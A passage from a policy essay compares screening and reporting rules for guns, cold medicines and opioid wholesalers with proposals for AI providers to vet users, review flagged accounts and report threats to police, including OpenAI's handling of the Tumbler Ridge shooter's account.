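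RAND, a US research organisation, has spent a decade reviewing these studies. Its fifth and last scheduled review covers 207 of them, up from 67 in the first. RAND (2026) reported increased confidence that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce both total and firearm homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) notes that RAND still rates this evidence as only "limited". RAND gives a higher rating, "moderate", to the evidence that dealers' background checks reduce firearm homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides.

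RAND's ratings describe how firm the evidence is, not how much a law achieves, so this is compatible with the state studies, in which permits had large effects and private-sale checks had none. A policy with a large effect in two states can receive a lower rating than one with a small effect that researchers have found repeatedly. The Trace (2024) reported that RAND's previous edition had also found limited evidence that licensing may decrease mass shootings, which are so rare that any estimate is uncertain.

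The gun studies can't separate the effects of a permit's parts, which makes my reading harder to defend. Nobody knows how much of the benefit comes from fingerprints, facing a police officer, training or the wait, and a selfie and a two-day online review reproduce very little of that process. The studies give some reason to think that tougher vetting helps, but they don't show which document Anthropic should ask for.

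Eligibility can also change after the sale. Napoletano reports moderate evidence that laws barring people under domestic-violence restraining orders from having guns reduce killings of intimate partners, and the evidence is stronger for laws that also make them surrender the guns they own. An AI provider can withdraw access much more easily, by closing the account of a customer who no longer qualifies.

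### Recording purchases or requiring a prescription

Cold medicines allow a similar comparison between light and heavy screening. Oregon began requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and Mississippi followed in 2010. Many other states chose electronic tracking, in which pharmacies share a database that can block a sale once a buyer reaches the legal limit.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, compared the approaches in 2013. Reported methamphetamine laboratory incidents had fallen by more than 90 percent in Oregon since 2004, and they also fell in Mississippi after its law took effect. Tracking helped pharmacies enforce the limits, but GAO did not find that it had reduced these incidents. Buyers could each stay under the limit and pool what they bought.

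Oregon's figure overstates the effect of the prescription rule, because much of the decline came before 2006. Stomberg and Sharma (2012) pointed out that neighbouring states without the rule also saw large declines. The evidence for an effect is somewhat stronger in Mississippi, where Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) also found fewer small laboratories after the change. Fewer laboratories does not necessarily mean that people used less of the drug. Both states ended the prescription requirement in January 2022.

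A prescription requirement means a doctor has to agree that the patient needs the medicine. It also discourages many people from buying it at all. Some of the fall in the number of laboratories may therefore have come from less pseudoephedrine being in circulation, rather than from doctors spotting criminals. An AI provider could get the same effect by making its application form longer, but honest customers would give up as well.

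Pharmacists in Western Australia enter the identification of anyone asking for pseudoephedrine into an online system called ProjectSTOP, which shows recent purchases and refusals at other pharmacies. Using it was voluntary from April 2007 and became compulsory in November 2010. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) analysed almost 2.6 million requests from 572 pharmacies, looking for a sudden jump when recording became compulsory or a change in the trend afterwards.

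They found no jump in total requests. Adjusted for population and season, requests then fell by about 7 percent a year, compared with an earlier, statistically insignificant decline of 3 percent a year. Refusals had been rising by 14 percent a year, but they levelled off for several months and then fell by about 20 percent a year.

Hattingh and colleagues took this as a sign that the system had worked against suspicious sales. It may have, since refusals go down if known offenders stop trying. But refusals also go down if offenders borrow other people's identification or find another supplier, and the study had no comparison state to show whether requests were falling anyway. Many pharmacies had also joined before they had to, so the "before" and "after" periods are not clearly separated.

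Pharmacy staff refused 0.9 percent of requests, but they recorded more than twice as many, 2.2 percent, as "safety sales", a category for supplying the product because they were worried about safety. A computer can flag a customer, but staff have to refuse him in person, a risk AI providers avoid because they can refuse people remotely.

### The case for checking users of AI models

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes customer screening for AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. Its three "tiers" are layers of checking, not levels of access. A researcher first applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the planned use. The provider decides which institutions to trust, and refuses anyone who is on certain government lists, such as sanctions lists, or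 has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

Next, software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. The last layer tracks a user's behaviour over a longer period and flags activity that doesn't match the declared research. A human reviews the case before the user loses access.

In their example, a reviewer compares what a user produces with the purpose the user declared. A researcher working on an influenza vaccine may produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer who sees the declared purpose can let the work continue. Someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes would have to explain the same output. Checking output this way makes a written statement of purpose useful, whereas it has little use when a chemical company only files it.

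The proposal assumes that nobody can reliably judge whether a new biological design is dangerous just by looking at it. Comparing designs with known pathogens catches only those that resemble them. This is a strong argument against relying on filters alone. It also means that the proposal's own output check will miss the most novel threats, so the proposal depends heavily on vetting the researcher properly at the start.

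A university certainly knows better than an AI company whether someone works in its laboratory, but it may know much less about what that person types into a model at home. Feldman and colleagues accept that institutions have a limited view of how researchers use the tools, so they want the provider to keep monitoring that use.

They also expect institutions to vet carefully because a careless one could lose access for everyone there. I doubt providers would find this threat easy to carry out. Cutting off a large university would punish hundreds of honest scientists for one colleague's misconduct, and the provider would lose a customer. A list of banned users shared between providers would be more practical, and would stop those users from moving to a competitor. But a mistaken entry would deny an innocent researcher access everywhere, and under the proposal, each provider would have to work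 out its own appeals process.

The model for these checks is banking, where firms verify customers and monitor their transactions. Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems still handle enormous volumes, so large-scale screening is clearly possible. This is a good answer to the worry that screening would halt research, but it doesn't show how much money laundering the checks prevent, so we can't use it to estimate how much biological misuse they would prevent.

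Wybitul argues more broadly for matching answers to users' credentials. A verified credential is much harder to fake than a claim users make about themselves in the chat, so the provider should refuse ambiguous requests unless the user has the right credential.

Wybitul's scheme would also make it harder to split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. Each question might pass a filter on its own, but the attacker would need credentials for every restricted subject. In biology, he suggests an identity check for moderate-risk material and a biosafety certificate for high-risk material. He estimates that an identity check costs under $2 per user.

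Wybitul argues that screening is a strict improvement when providers apply it only to requests they would otherwise refuse. This is true for honest users, who can either verify themselves or accept the refusal they would have received anyway. But screening may reduce safety, because a malicious expert who passes verification could get help that he would otherwise have been refused. Wybitul replies that providers can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but nobody has tested whether they can.

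He also considers requiring verification for some requests that models currently answer. As a worst case for users, he imagines a badly calibrated system that requires it for every question about pathogens. This would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, which he compares with the roughly 0.5 percent that an existing safety filter wrongly refuses. The average is low, but the inconvenience would fall mostly on biologists, some of whom would face it every day. The figure also doesn't apply to computer security, because code makes up a much larger share of what people use these models for.

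### Insiders and the fear of getting caught

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that a credential shows competence and makes its owner easier to trace, but is weak evidence of intent. An insider can pass the checks with genuine credentials. In 2025 two Americans pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks they had helped carry out while employed to help victims of such attacks, one in incident response and the other in ransom negotiation. Judged by their credentials, people like them are who a provider would want to approve for defensive work.

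Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the insider problem, since a researcher with a real job could explore a model slowly and stay close to the declared project. They also accept that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. They think screening is most useful against lone actors.

They reply that accountability deters people even when it can't reveal their intentions. An approved user knows that the provider has their name, their employer and a record of their requests. A certified tester could lose their career as well as their account. On this view, a passport check is useful even though it establishes only identity, because it changes what the customer expects to happen after an attack.

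There is little direct evidence. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2009 study by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, who surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. Those who were more aware of monitoring and other security measures expected more severe or more certain punishment, and those who expected severe punishment reported less intention to misuse the company's systems. But the participants were responding to hypothetical scenarios, and their answers about acts like snooping through an employer's files are weak evidence of what would deter someone from extorting a hospital.

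The fall in refused sales in Western Australia at least reflects real behaviour. People may have stopped trying to buy because pharmacists could see their history, but other explanations fit just as well. The gun permit studies have the same problem. Fingerprinting might deter people who plan to buy for somebody else, but the estimates can't separate that effect from those of the rest of the law.

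I still expect deterrence to have some effect, particularly on professionals with a lot to lose. It depends on investigators being able to connect an attack with the account used to help prepare it. A provider's logs can help them do that, provided the account is in the name of the person who used it.

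## Reporting suspicious orders

A customer who passes every check can still start placing unusual orders later, so the older regimes require sellers to monitor existing customers' orders and report suspicious ones to the authorities. The United States has tested this duty most thoroughly on wholesalers of opioid painkillers and other controlled medicines. Although these are finished drugs rather than precursors, the DEA supervises both trades and the reporting duties are similar.

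Under US law, an order can be suspicious because of its unusual size, pattern or frequency, and DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* notes that other features can also make it suspicious. Wholesalers must run a system to detect suspicious orders and report any they find to DEA. Sellers of scheduled chemicals must also report extraordinary quantities and uncommon methods of payment or delivery.

### One order through the system

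Masters Pharmaceutical sold medicines in bulk to pharmacies across the United States. In 2009 it paid $500,000 to settle the DEA's allegations that it had ignored suspicious orders from internet pharmacies, and it agreed to build a monitoring system. *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a federal appeals court ruling, described how the system was supposed to work. For each drug, a computer program set a customer's limit at their highest monthly total in the past six months.

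Suppose the most oxycodone a pharmacy ordered in any of the previous six months was 10,000 tablets. It orders 6,000 tablets, then another 5,000 two weeks later. The second order brings the 30-day total to 11,000, so the program holds it. The program would also hold an order if the pharmacy ordered more often than in any of those months, or at an unusual time.

An employee then had to call the pharmacy, ask for an explanation and verify it independently. The employee also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month and read the pharmacy's file, including notes from any site visits. A long queue at a strange hour and several cars with out-of-state number plates were both warning signs. If everything was consistent with a legitimate business, Masters could ship the order without reporting it. Otherwise it had to report the order to DEA and, under its own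 rules, refuse to fill it.

A wholesaler can report the order at once and decline to ship, and has to investigate only if it still wants to make the sale.

Some very unusual orders are innocent. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* considers a pharmacy replacing its stock after looting, or ordering more because neighbouring pharmacies have closed. Either might place the largest order in its history. A supplier can't distinguish such an order from diversion by computer alone, but probably can by calling the pharmacy and checking the local news.

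### Deadlines, fixed counts and advance notices

According to the European Parliament, EU sellers of explosives precursors and online marketplaces must report a transaction within 24 hours of considering it suspicious. Sellers may refuse the sale but must report it either way. Each country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) give examples of changes that should make a seller check a business customer again, such as a request for much more than usual without a logical explanation, or a new delivery address, payment method or contact details. None of these changes proves much, since firms often move offices.

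The short deadline makes sense for explosives because a bomb maker may need only one purchase, whereas a corrupt pharmacy has to keep ordering. But the deadline starts only when the seller becomes suspicious, so it never starts for a seller that doesn't look closely at its orders.

US gun dealers have a simpler rule. A dealer who sells two or more handguns to the same buyer within five consecutive business days must report the sales to ATF and to state or local police by the end of the day. In 2011 ATF began requiring a similar report for certain semi-automatic rifles in the four states that border Mexico. The report doesn't stop the sale, and the dealer must file it whether or not the purchases seem suspicious. That makes the rule easy to enforce, but it treats a collector who buys a pair of pistols like a trafficker, and a single purchase doesn't trigger it, however odd.

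The UN's pre-export notices go further and cover every planned shipment of an internationally scheduled precursor when the importing country has asked for such notices. More than 190 countries and territories used the online system in 2025, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment*. The year's total of about 34,000 shipments averages fewer than 180 per country. Large trading nations handle many more, but still few enough for officials to look at individual shipments.

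In March 2025 authorities used the system to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make an estimated 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) notes that governments had placed the chemical under international control only in December 2024. The timing suggests that listing a chemical can help quickly once the listing takes effect. But INCB chose this case as a success story, and one interception can't show how many diverted shipments went through unquestioned.

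### What the opioid wholesalers shipped

The Washington Post analysed DEA sales records that courts ordered released in 2019. It counted about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills supplied in the United States from 2006 through 2012, or roughly 36 a year for every person in the country. Doctors had prescribed most of them. Wholesalers were supposed to notice pharmacies whose orders were implausible, and some of these pharmacies were easy to spot. A congressional committee found that wholesalers sent 20.8 million opioid pills in about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of around 3,000 people.

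Some of the largest sellers sent DEA very few reports. In Colorado, McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, according to the US Justice Department. All 16 involved one customer that McKesson had recently dropped. The company agreed in 2017 to pay $150 million.

Frier Levitt's *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Proposed Two Option Format for Suspicious Order Reporting* notes that an earlier settlement with DEA, in 2008, let McKesson ship an unusual order without reporting it if a detailed review found a legitimate purpose. The law firm argues that a reader could reasonably take this to mean that only orders linked to diversion needed a report, yet DEA later penalised McKesson for not reporting unusual ones. McKesson's defenders could fairly complain of mixed signals, but the company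 would still have needed a detailed review to clear each unusual order, and it is hard to believe that such reviews left only one suspicious customer in five years.

The same disagreement was central to the Masters case. In 2013, DEA accused the company of failing to report suspicious oxycodone orders and of shipping millions of doses to eight illegitimate pharmacies in Florida and Nevada. An administrative judge first sided largely with Masters, reasoning that it had to report a held order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was likely to be diverting drugs. DEA's acting head rejected that standard because suspecting diversion takes far less evidence than finding it likely. The appeals court upheld his decision in 2017, ruling that an order the computer held for its unusual size, frequency or pattern was suspicious unless an investigation removed the suspicion.

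Masters' staff often didn't investigate held orders. They deleted some and reduced others until they looked normal, then filled the reduced orders. When they did call pharmacies, they accepted weak explanations. One pharmacy attributed its large orders to two small nursing homes, and nobody recorded the homes' names or number of residents. Another pointed to the 60 doctors in its building, and nobody asked whether those doctors prescribed strong painkillers. Employees repeatedly noted that they were filling orders "with reservation" but didn't report them to DEA.

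The pharmacies' accounts with Masters contained plenty more evidence. One pharmacy took cash for 85 percent of its controlled-drug prescriptions. Another paid Masters $39 for oxycodone when insurers reimbursed only $32, so it was unclear how it could profit from lawful sales. DEA revoked Masters' registration, and the court upheld the decision.

Shrinking an order may have kept some oxycodone off the street, as Pillard acknowledged. But it also hid the pharmacy's original request from DEA, and an attempt to buy an unusual amount is strong evidence that a pharmacy is operating illegally.

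In 2021 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, the three largest wholesalers, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by states and local governments. They must refuse and report suspicious orders, which makes it harder for some patients with genuine prescriptions to get their medicine. The agreement bars their sales staff from influencing decisions about which orders are suspicious. It also created an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data, so each can see more of what a pharmacy is buying.

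### Why the warnings failed

The settlement terms indicate what had gone wrong inside the companies. Wholesalers earned money on every box they shipped and risked losing a regular customer if they reported an order. Employees therefore had an obvious reason to accept a weak explanation instead of calling DEA.

Each wholesaler also saw only its own sales, so it could miss a pharmacy that bought ordinary amounts from several suppliers but an extraordinary amount in total. DEA had the total because wholesalers and manufacturers regularly sent it their sales data, but for years it did not share that total with them. In 2018 it started letting a wholesaler look up how many others had recently supplied the same drug to a customer.

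DEA made poor use of the reports it did receive. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found that DEA's central database contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others reported to local DEA offices, which did not add the reports to the database. Congress had ordered a proper central system the year before, and DEA's *ARCOS Targeting* confirms that wholesalers must now report to a central system.

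More reports would not necessarily have helped. Some wholesalers used to send DEA monthly lists of unusually large orders they had already shipped. DEA told them in 2007 that these lists didn't meet their reporting duty. An investigator who receives a long list of completed sales still has to work out which ones matter, and the drugs have already gone.

The wholesalers argued that they were supplying DEA-registered pharmacies, which were filling prescriptions from licensed doctors, and that DEA could see the national sales figures. This is largely right as a criticism of DEA, but it doesn't excuse employees who deleted suspicious orders.

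A malicious subscriber brings in little money, so an AI provider has less reason to protect him than a wholesaler had to protect a pharmacy that bought thousands of tablets a month. But honest customers tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent fantasies, and some would leave if they thought staff were passing conversations to the police. A provider might therefore under-report to protect its reputation for privacy.

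### Ten malicious customers in a million

AI providers also face a harder statistical problem. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 10 are malicious, and quite a good automatic alarm that flags 90 percent of the malicious customers and 1 percent of the others. It would flag nine malicious customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, so a flagged customer would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being malicious.

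Catching all 10 malicious customers would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, but the provider would still flag 1,000 innocent people. If it sent every name to the police, officers would soon stop reading the reports, much as the DEA neglected the reports it received.

So the provider needs a second stage of review. The table shows how the result depends on human reviewers' mistakes about innocent customers, assuming they correctly refer eight of the nine malicious ones.

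| Share of innocent flagged customers whom reviewers wrongly refer | Innocent people referred | Malicious people referred | Share of referrals that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |

To make half the referrals correct, reviewers would have to clear more than 99.9 percent of the innocent people while missing only one of the nine attackers. They would need to be this accurate because, before the alarm, the odds that a given customer is malicious are only 1 to 99,999. The alarm is 90 times as likely to go off for a malicious customer as for an innocent one, which raises the odds to about 1 to 1,100. To make the odds even, the review would then have to find evidence about 1,100 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an innocent customer.

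Reviewers need information beyond the original message, which is why Masters' rules called for dispensing records and site visits. A reviewer could ask the hospital's security engineer for the hospital's written permission to test the server.

Police might reasonably want to hear about a one in ten chance of a school shooting, but not about a one in ten chance that someone is breaking into a games server. The right threshold for reporting depends on how serious the harm would be and on what happens to innocent people whom the provider reports.

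The work also grows with the customer base. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 2,500 hours, a little more than one person's working year. At the same rates, 500 million customers would trigger five million alarms, and the provider would need about 700 full-time reviewers to examine each flagged customer once a year.

Access tiers could raise the share of alarms that are true. If all 10 malicious customers were among 10,000 vetted users of the most dangerous abilities, the same alarm would produce nine true alarms and about 100 false ones. This depends on attackers applying for the restricted tier rather than using stolen accounts or another company's model.

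Opioid wholesalers could detect suspicious customers much more easily than AI providers can. They monitored tens of thousands of pharmacies rather than hundreds of millions of people, and a pharmacy that sold to the black market gave them new evidence every week through its orders. Their reporting still failed, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

### What AI providers do with an alarm

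If a vetted security customer is exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rule, Anthropic can't review that customer's past conversations when it later becomes suspicious. Anthropic plans to offer eligible organisations a system that keeps the data in cloud storage they control, which would at least preserve a record.

OpenAI's process for threats of violence resembles the one at Masters. An automatic system flags a conversation in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and a human reviews it. If the reviewer finds an imminent threat, OpenAI may tell the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The reviewer has much more evidence than a wholesaler with an order form, because the reviewer can read the customer's own words. But people also write crime novels and vent their anger, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community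 safety* (2026) that many conversations about violence are fictional, historical or personal.

AI providers usually respond to misuse by banning the account, and they sometimes publish what they found. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes a group of banned accounts that promoted a supposed Israeli think tank while hiding their Russian origins. Public threat reports like this help researchers and other companies recognise a campaign, and wholesalers had no equivalent. But the reports cover only the cases that a provider detects and chooses to publish.

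Referrals to the police are rarer. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company did not break the figure down, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that it gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027. To place OpenAI in the table above, readers would need those reports to include the number of accounts flagged, the number reviewed, and how often police found a real threat.

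*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic voluntarily reporting two Claude conversations to police within six weeks. One user had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold it used in either case.

Reports of child sexual exploitation go first to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit that gives them a second review outside the AI company and passes them to the police. No similar body reviews reports about customers who seem to be planning a shooting or a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child sexual exploitation reports for the first half of 2026, a monthly rate roughly 300 times that of its police referrals later in the year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the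 same user.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, later wrote to the Canadian government that this was because the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

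Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it.

On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, including five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching returning banned users had missed.

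Like Masters' reduced orders, the ban limited what the customer could get but did not warn the authorities. OpenAI's old threshold also resembled the one DEA rejected in Masters' case, since it required staff to conclude that violence was likely rather than merely suspect it. An important legal difference is that Masters broke a federal reporting rule, while it is uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report.

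OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It now accepts that there may be an imminent risk even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time, and it has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the original decision too harshly. OpenAI hasn't published how many other accounts it banned for violent content in 2025 without calling the police, so outsiders can't tell whether this one stood out. It's also unclear what the police could have done with a report eight months before the attack. But they could have compared it with what they already knew about the person, which OpenAI had no access to.

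Concerns inside the company went beyond this case. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article about employees who warned that OpenAI was failing to report violent threats.

### Laws on reporting dangerous customers

At the start of December 2026, AI providers' clearest legal duty was still the US requirement to report apparent child sexual exploitation. No general US federal law required them to report a customer who seemed likely to commit another kind of violence or a cyberattack.

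Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations with users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii as the states where these laws are already in effect. The other nine laws take effect in 2027. All 12 require a provider to try to refer suicidal users to crisis services, and Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover users who talk about harming others, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Such a referral differs from a report to the police that names the user.

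The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. A hosting service that suspects a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. But the Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, and it is unsettled whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts.

After the Tumbler Ridge attack, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, and a parliamentary committee was still holding hearings on it at the beginning of December (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). The bill would require companies to disclose their criteria and processes for notifying the police, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). It would also require chatbots to interrupt users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone and direct them to a crisis service with a human available.

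The bill does not require companies to report the user. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that it relies on companies publishing their policies and statistics instead of a duty to report incidents. The new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. But officials told Reuters that the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, as Cheng reported in June.

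British Columbia's attorney general wants to go further and has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The main practical objection is the base-rate problem. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that Canada could introduce a reporting duty, but reporting every suspicion was "just not workable".

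The Masters standard would be especially hard to copy for chatbots. The DEA can ask for a report on every unexplained unusual order because the subject is a licensed business that has agreed to be closely supervised. A mistaken report about a chatbot user can send armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel. A workable law would probably need a higher threshold than suspicion and a body to review reports before they reach local police, as already happens with reports of child exploitation.

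### Warnings between providers

A banned customer can try another provider, and some attackers use several at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes groups that use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider may then see only a harmless-looking part of the project, just as each wholesaler saw only part of a pharmacy's orders.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. Providers also publish threat reports, which let competitors look for the same methods of misuse. But there is no public evidence that providers routinely tell one another which customers they have banned, and no law requires them to.

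The wholesalers' clearinghouse would be hard to reproduce for ordinary chatbot users. Every pharmacy has a DEA registration, so three companies can easily recognise the same customer. A chatbot user, however, can open several accounts with different email addresses. A clearinghouse would be much easier to set up for vetted organisations, because Anthropic already collects their business registration numbers.

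## Licensing the seller

Masters Pharmaceutical kept filling suspicious orders after settling with the DEA, so the agency eventually revoked the company's registration to distribute controlled drugs. A duty to screen customers would be much weaker if a seller who ignored it could pay a fine and stay in business. Licensing lets the government threaten to close such a seller. It also gives the government a list of sellers, a chance to reject some before they open, and a right to inspect their records.

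### The life of a gun dealer's licence

An applicant for a US dealer's licence must be at least 21, have premises to trade from, and be legally allowed to own a gun. Anyone who has wilfully broken federal gun law is ineligible. The applicant sends fingerprints and a photograph to ATF, pays $200 for a three-year licence, and certifies that the business will comply with state and local law. ATF has 60 days to decide and must issue the licence if the applicant meets the conditions.

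ATF refuses very few licence applicants. Its *Fact Sheet* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 lists 8,562 inspections of applicants and 14 refusals. Another 2,201 applicants withdrew or gave up, some presumably because they expected a refusal. A former ATF inspector told ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, about an applicant who planned to sell guns from his apartment in downtown Baltimore. The inspector raised concerns with his supervisor, who told him he had to approve the application.

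A licensed dealer must log every gun that enters or leaves the shop and keep the form each buyer fills in. ATF can inspect these records without a warrant, but only once every 12 months for a routine check.

The records are most useful when police recover a gun. Police send the serial number to ATF, which asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun. ATF then asks the wholesaler for the dealer's name and the dealer for the buyer's. The dealer has 24 hours to answer. ATF must trace each sale in turn because a 1986 law forbids a federal registry of gun sales. ATF received 654,879 trace requests in fiscal 2025.

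ProPublica describes a successful gun trace. In 2021, someone in Middletown, Connecticut, shot a man dead with a pistol that a shop in Raleigh, North Carolina, had sold six days earlier. Investigators obtained the shop's camera footage, which showed the buyer leaving and making a phone call, and later charged four people. The ringleader had acquired more than 100 guns through straw purchases, in which an eligible person buys a gun for someone else. Ten of those guns had turned up at crime scenes.

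The DEA registers chemical handlers in a similar way, but it has more discretion over applications. ATF mostly checks whether an applicant is disqualified, while the DEA can also refuse a distributor of List I chemicals if registration would be against the public interest, considering the firm's controls against diversion, its experience and its past compliance. A chemical firm must open its records to inspectors. If the DEA moves to revoke a registration, the firm can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court, as Masters did. The agency can suspend a registration immediately if it finds an imminent danger to the public.

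### A few shops and most of the traced guns

Licensing would be especially useful if a small number of bad sellers caused most of the harm, because the government could close them and leave the rest alone. Federal trace data seem to show this pattern. In 1998 ATF found that 1.2 percent of dealers had sold more than 57 percent of the crime guns it traced. Milwaukee Magazine's *Code of Silence* reported federal figures showing that 86 percent of dealers had no guns traced to them, while Badger Outdoors, a shop just outside Milwaukee, had 537.

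But big shops would have more traces even if every dealer were equally careful. Suppose one in 100 guns from any shop ends up at a crime scene. A shop that sells 5,000 guns a year would eventually have about 50 traces from each year's sales, and a hobbyist who sells ten would probably have none. A shop near a violent city will also attract more risky buyers than one in a quiet rural county.

California's records make it possible to adjust for sales volume. In *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023) studied more than 380,000 guns that police recovered between 2010 and 2021, and linked as many as they could to legal sales records. Before adjustment, 10 percent of dealers accounted for 95 percent of the crime guns. After adjusting for volume, about 12.5 percent of dealers accounted for close to 25 percent. That is still about twice their share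 of crime guns, but closing these dealers would leave about three-quarters of the crime guns unaddressed.

Some dealers seem riskier than their size would suggest. Laqueur and colleagues found that shops where more buyers failed the background check also sold more guns that police later recovered. A related California study, *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, found that a handgun was more likely to become a crime gun if a larger share of the guns its dealer sold in the previous year had already become crime guns. Neither finding proves misconduct, since a scrupulous dealer in a rough area might have many failed checks because it runs every one properly. The figures are still a sensible way to choose which shops to inspect first.

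Crime guns in California also became less concentrated among a few dealers. In 2010 a quarter of dealers accounted for half of the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, but by 2019 a quarter accounted for only 35 percent. State officials said this might be because they had shut down "dirty dealers". The large rise in sales might also explain the change, since it would spread crime guns across more shops even if no dealer behaved better.

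National figures of this kind are old because Congress began restricting the release of ATF's trace data in the early 2000s. California could do its own study because it requires local police to report recovered guns to the state.

### Pressure on dealers in Milwaukee, Chicago and Detroit

The gun dealer Badger Outdoors had sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals shortly after sale. In May 1999, after heavy criticism, it voluntarily stopped selling small, cheap handguns, which gave researchers an unusual chance to see what effect a single dealer could have.

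Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) compared these quick recoveries before and after the change, allowing for existing trends. Recoveries of guns that Badger had recently sold fell by 73 percent, and citywide recoveries of guns recently sold by any dealer fell by 44 percent. If criminals had just gone to another shop, the citywide figure should have fallen much less. They may have switched to older guns, though, a shift the study's main measure would miss. The study also examines a change at only one shop, which may have become more careful in other ways at the same time.

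The improvement did not last. *Study finds federal amendments increased gun sales diverted to criminals* reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University found a sharp rise in Badger's sales of guns linked to crime after Congress restricted the trace data. The researchers suspected that the shop had less to fear once the public could no longer see its figures. Their explanation fits the earlier episode, in which the shop reformed after bad publicity, but the timing alone can't rule out other causes.

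Years later, under another name, the shop tightened its standards again. This time other shops in the area began selling more guns that ended up with criminals, according to Dalton Daily Citizen's *How the nation's most notorious crime-gun store cleaned up its act*. Some buyers may have moved to those shops, but Milwaukee was also going through a surge in murders, so the increase might have happened anyway.

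In November 1998, Chicago police sent undercover officers into suburban gun shops, and many of the dozen dealers linked to the most crime guns made blatantly illegal sales (Webster 2003). ATF investigated them, and several faced prosecution. The city also sued dealers and gun makers. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, followed with their own stings and lawsuits in 1999.

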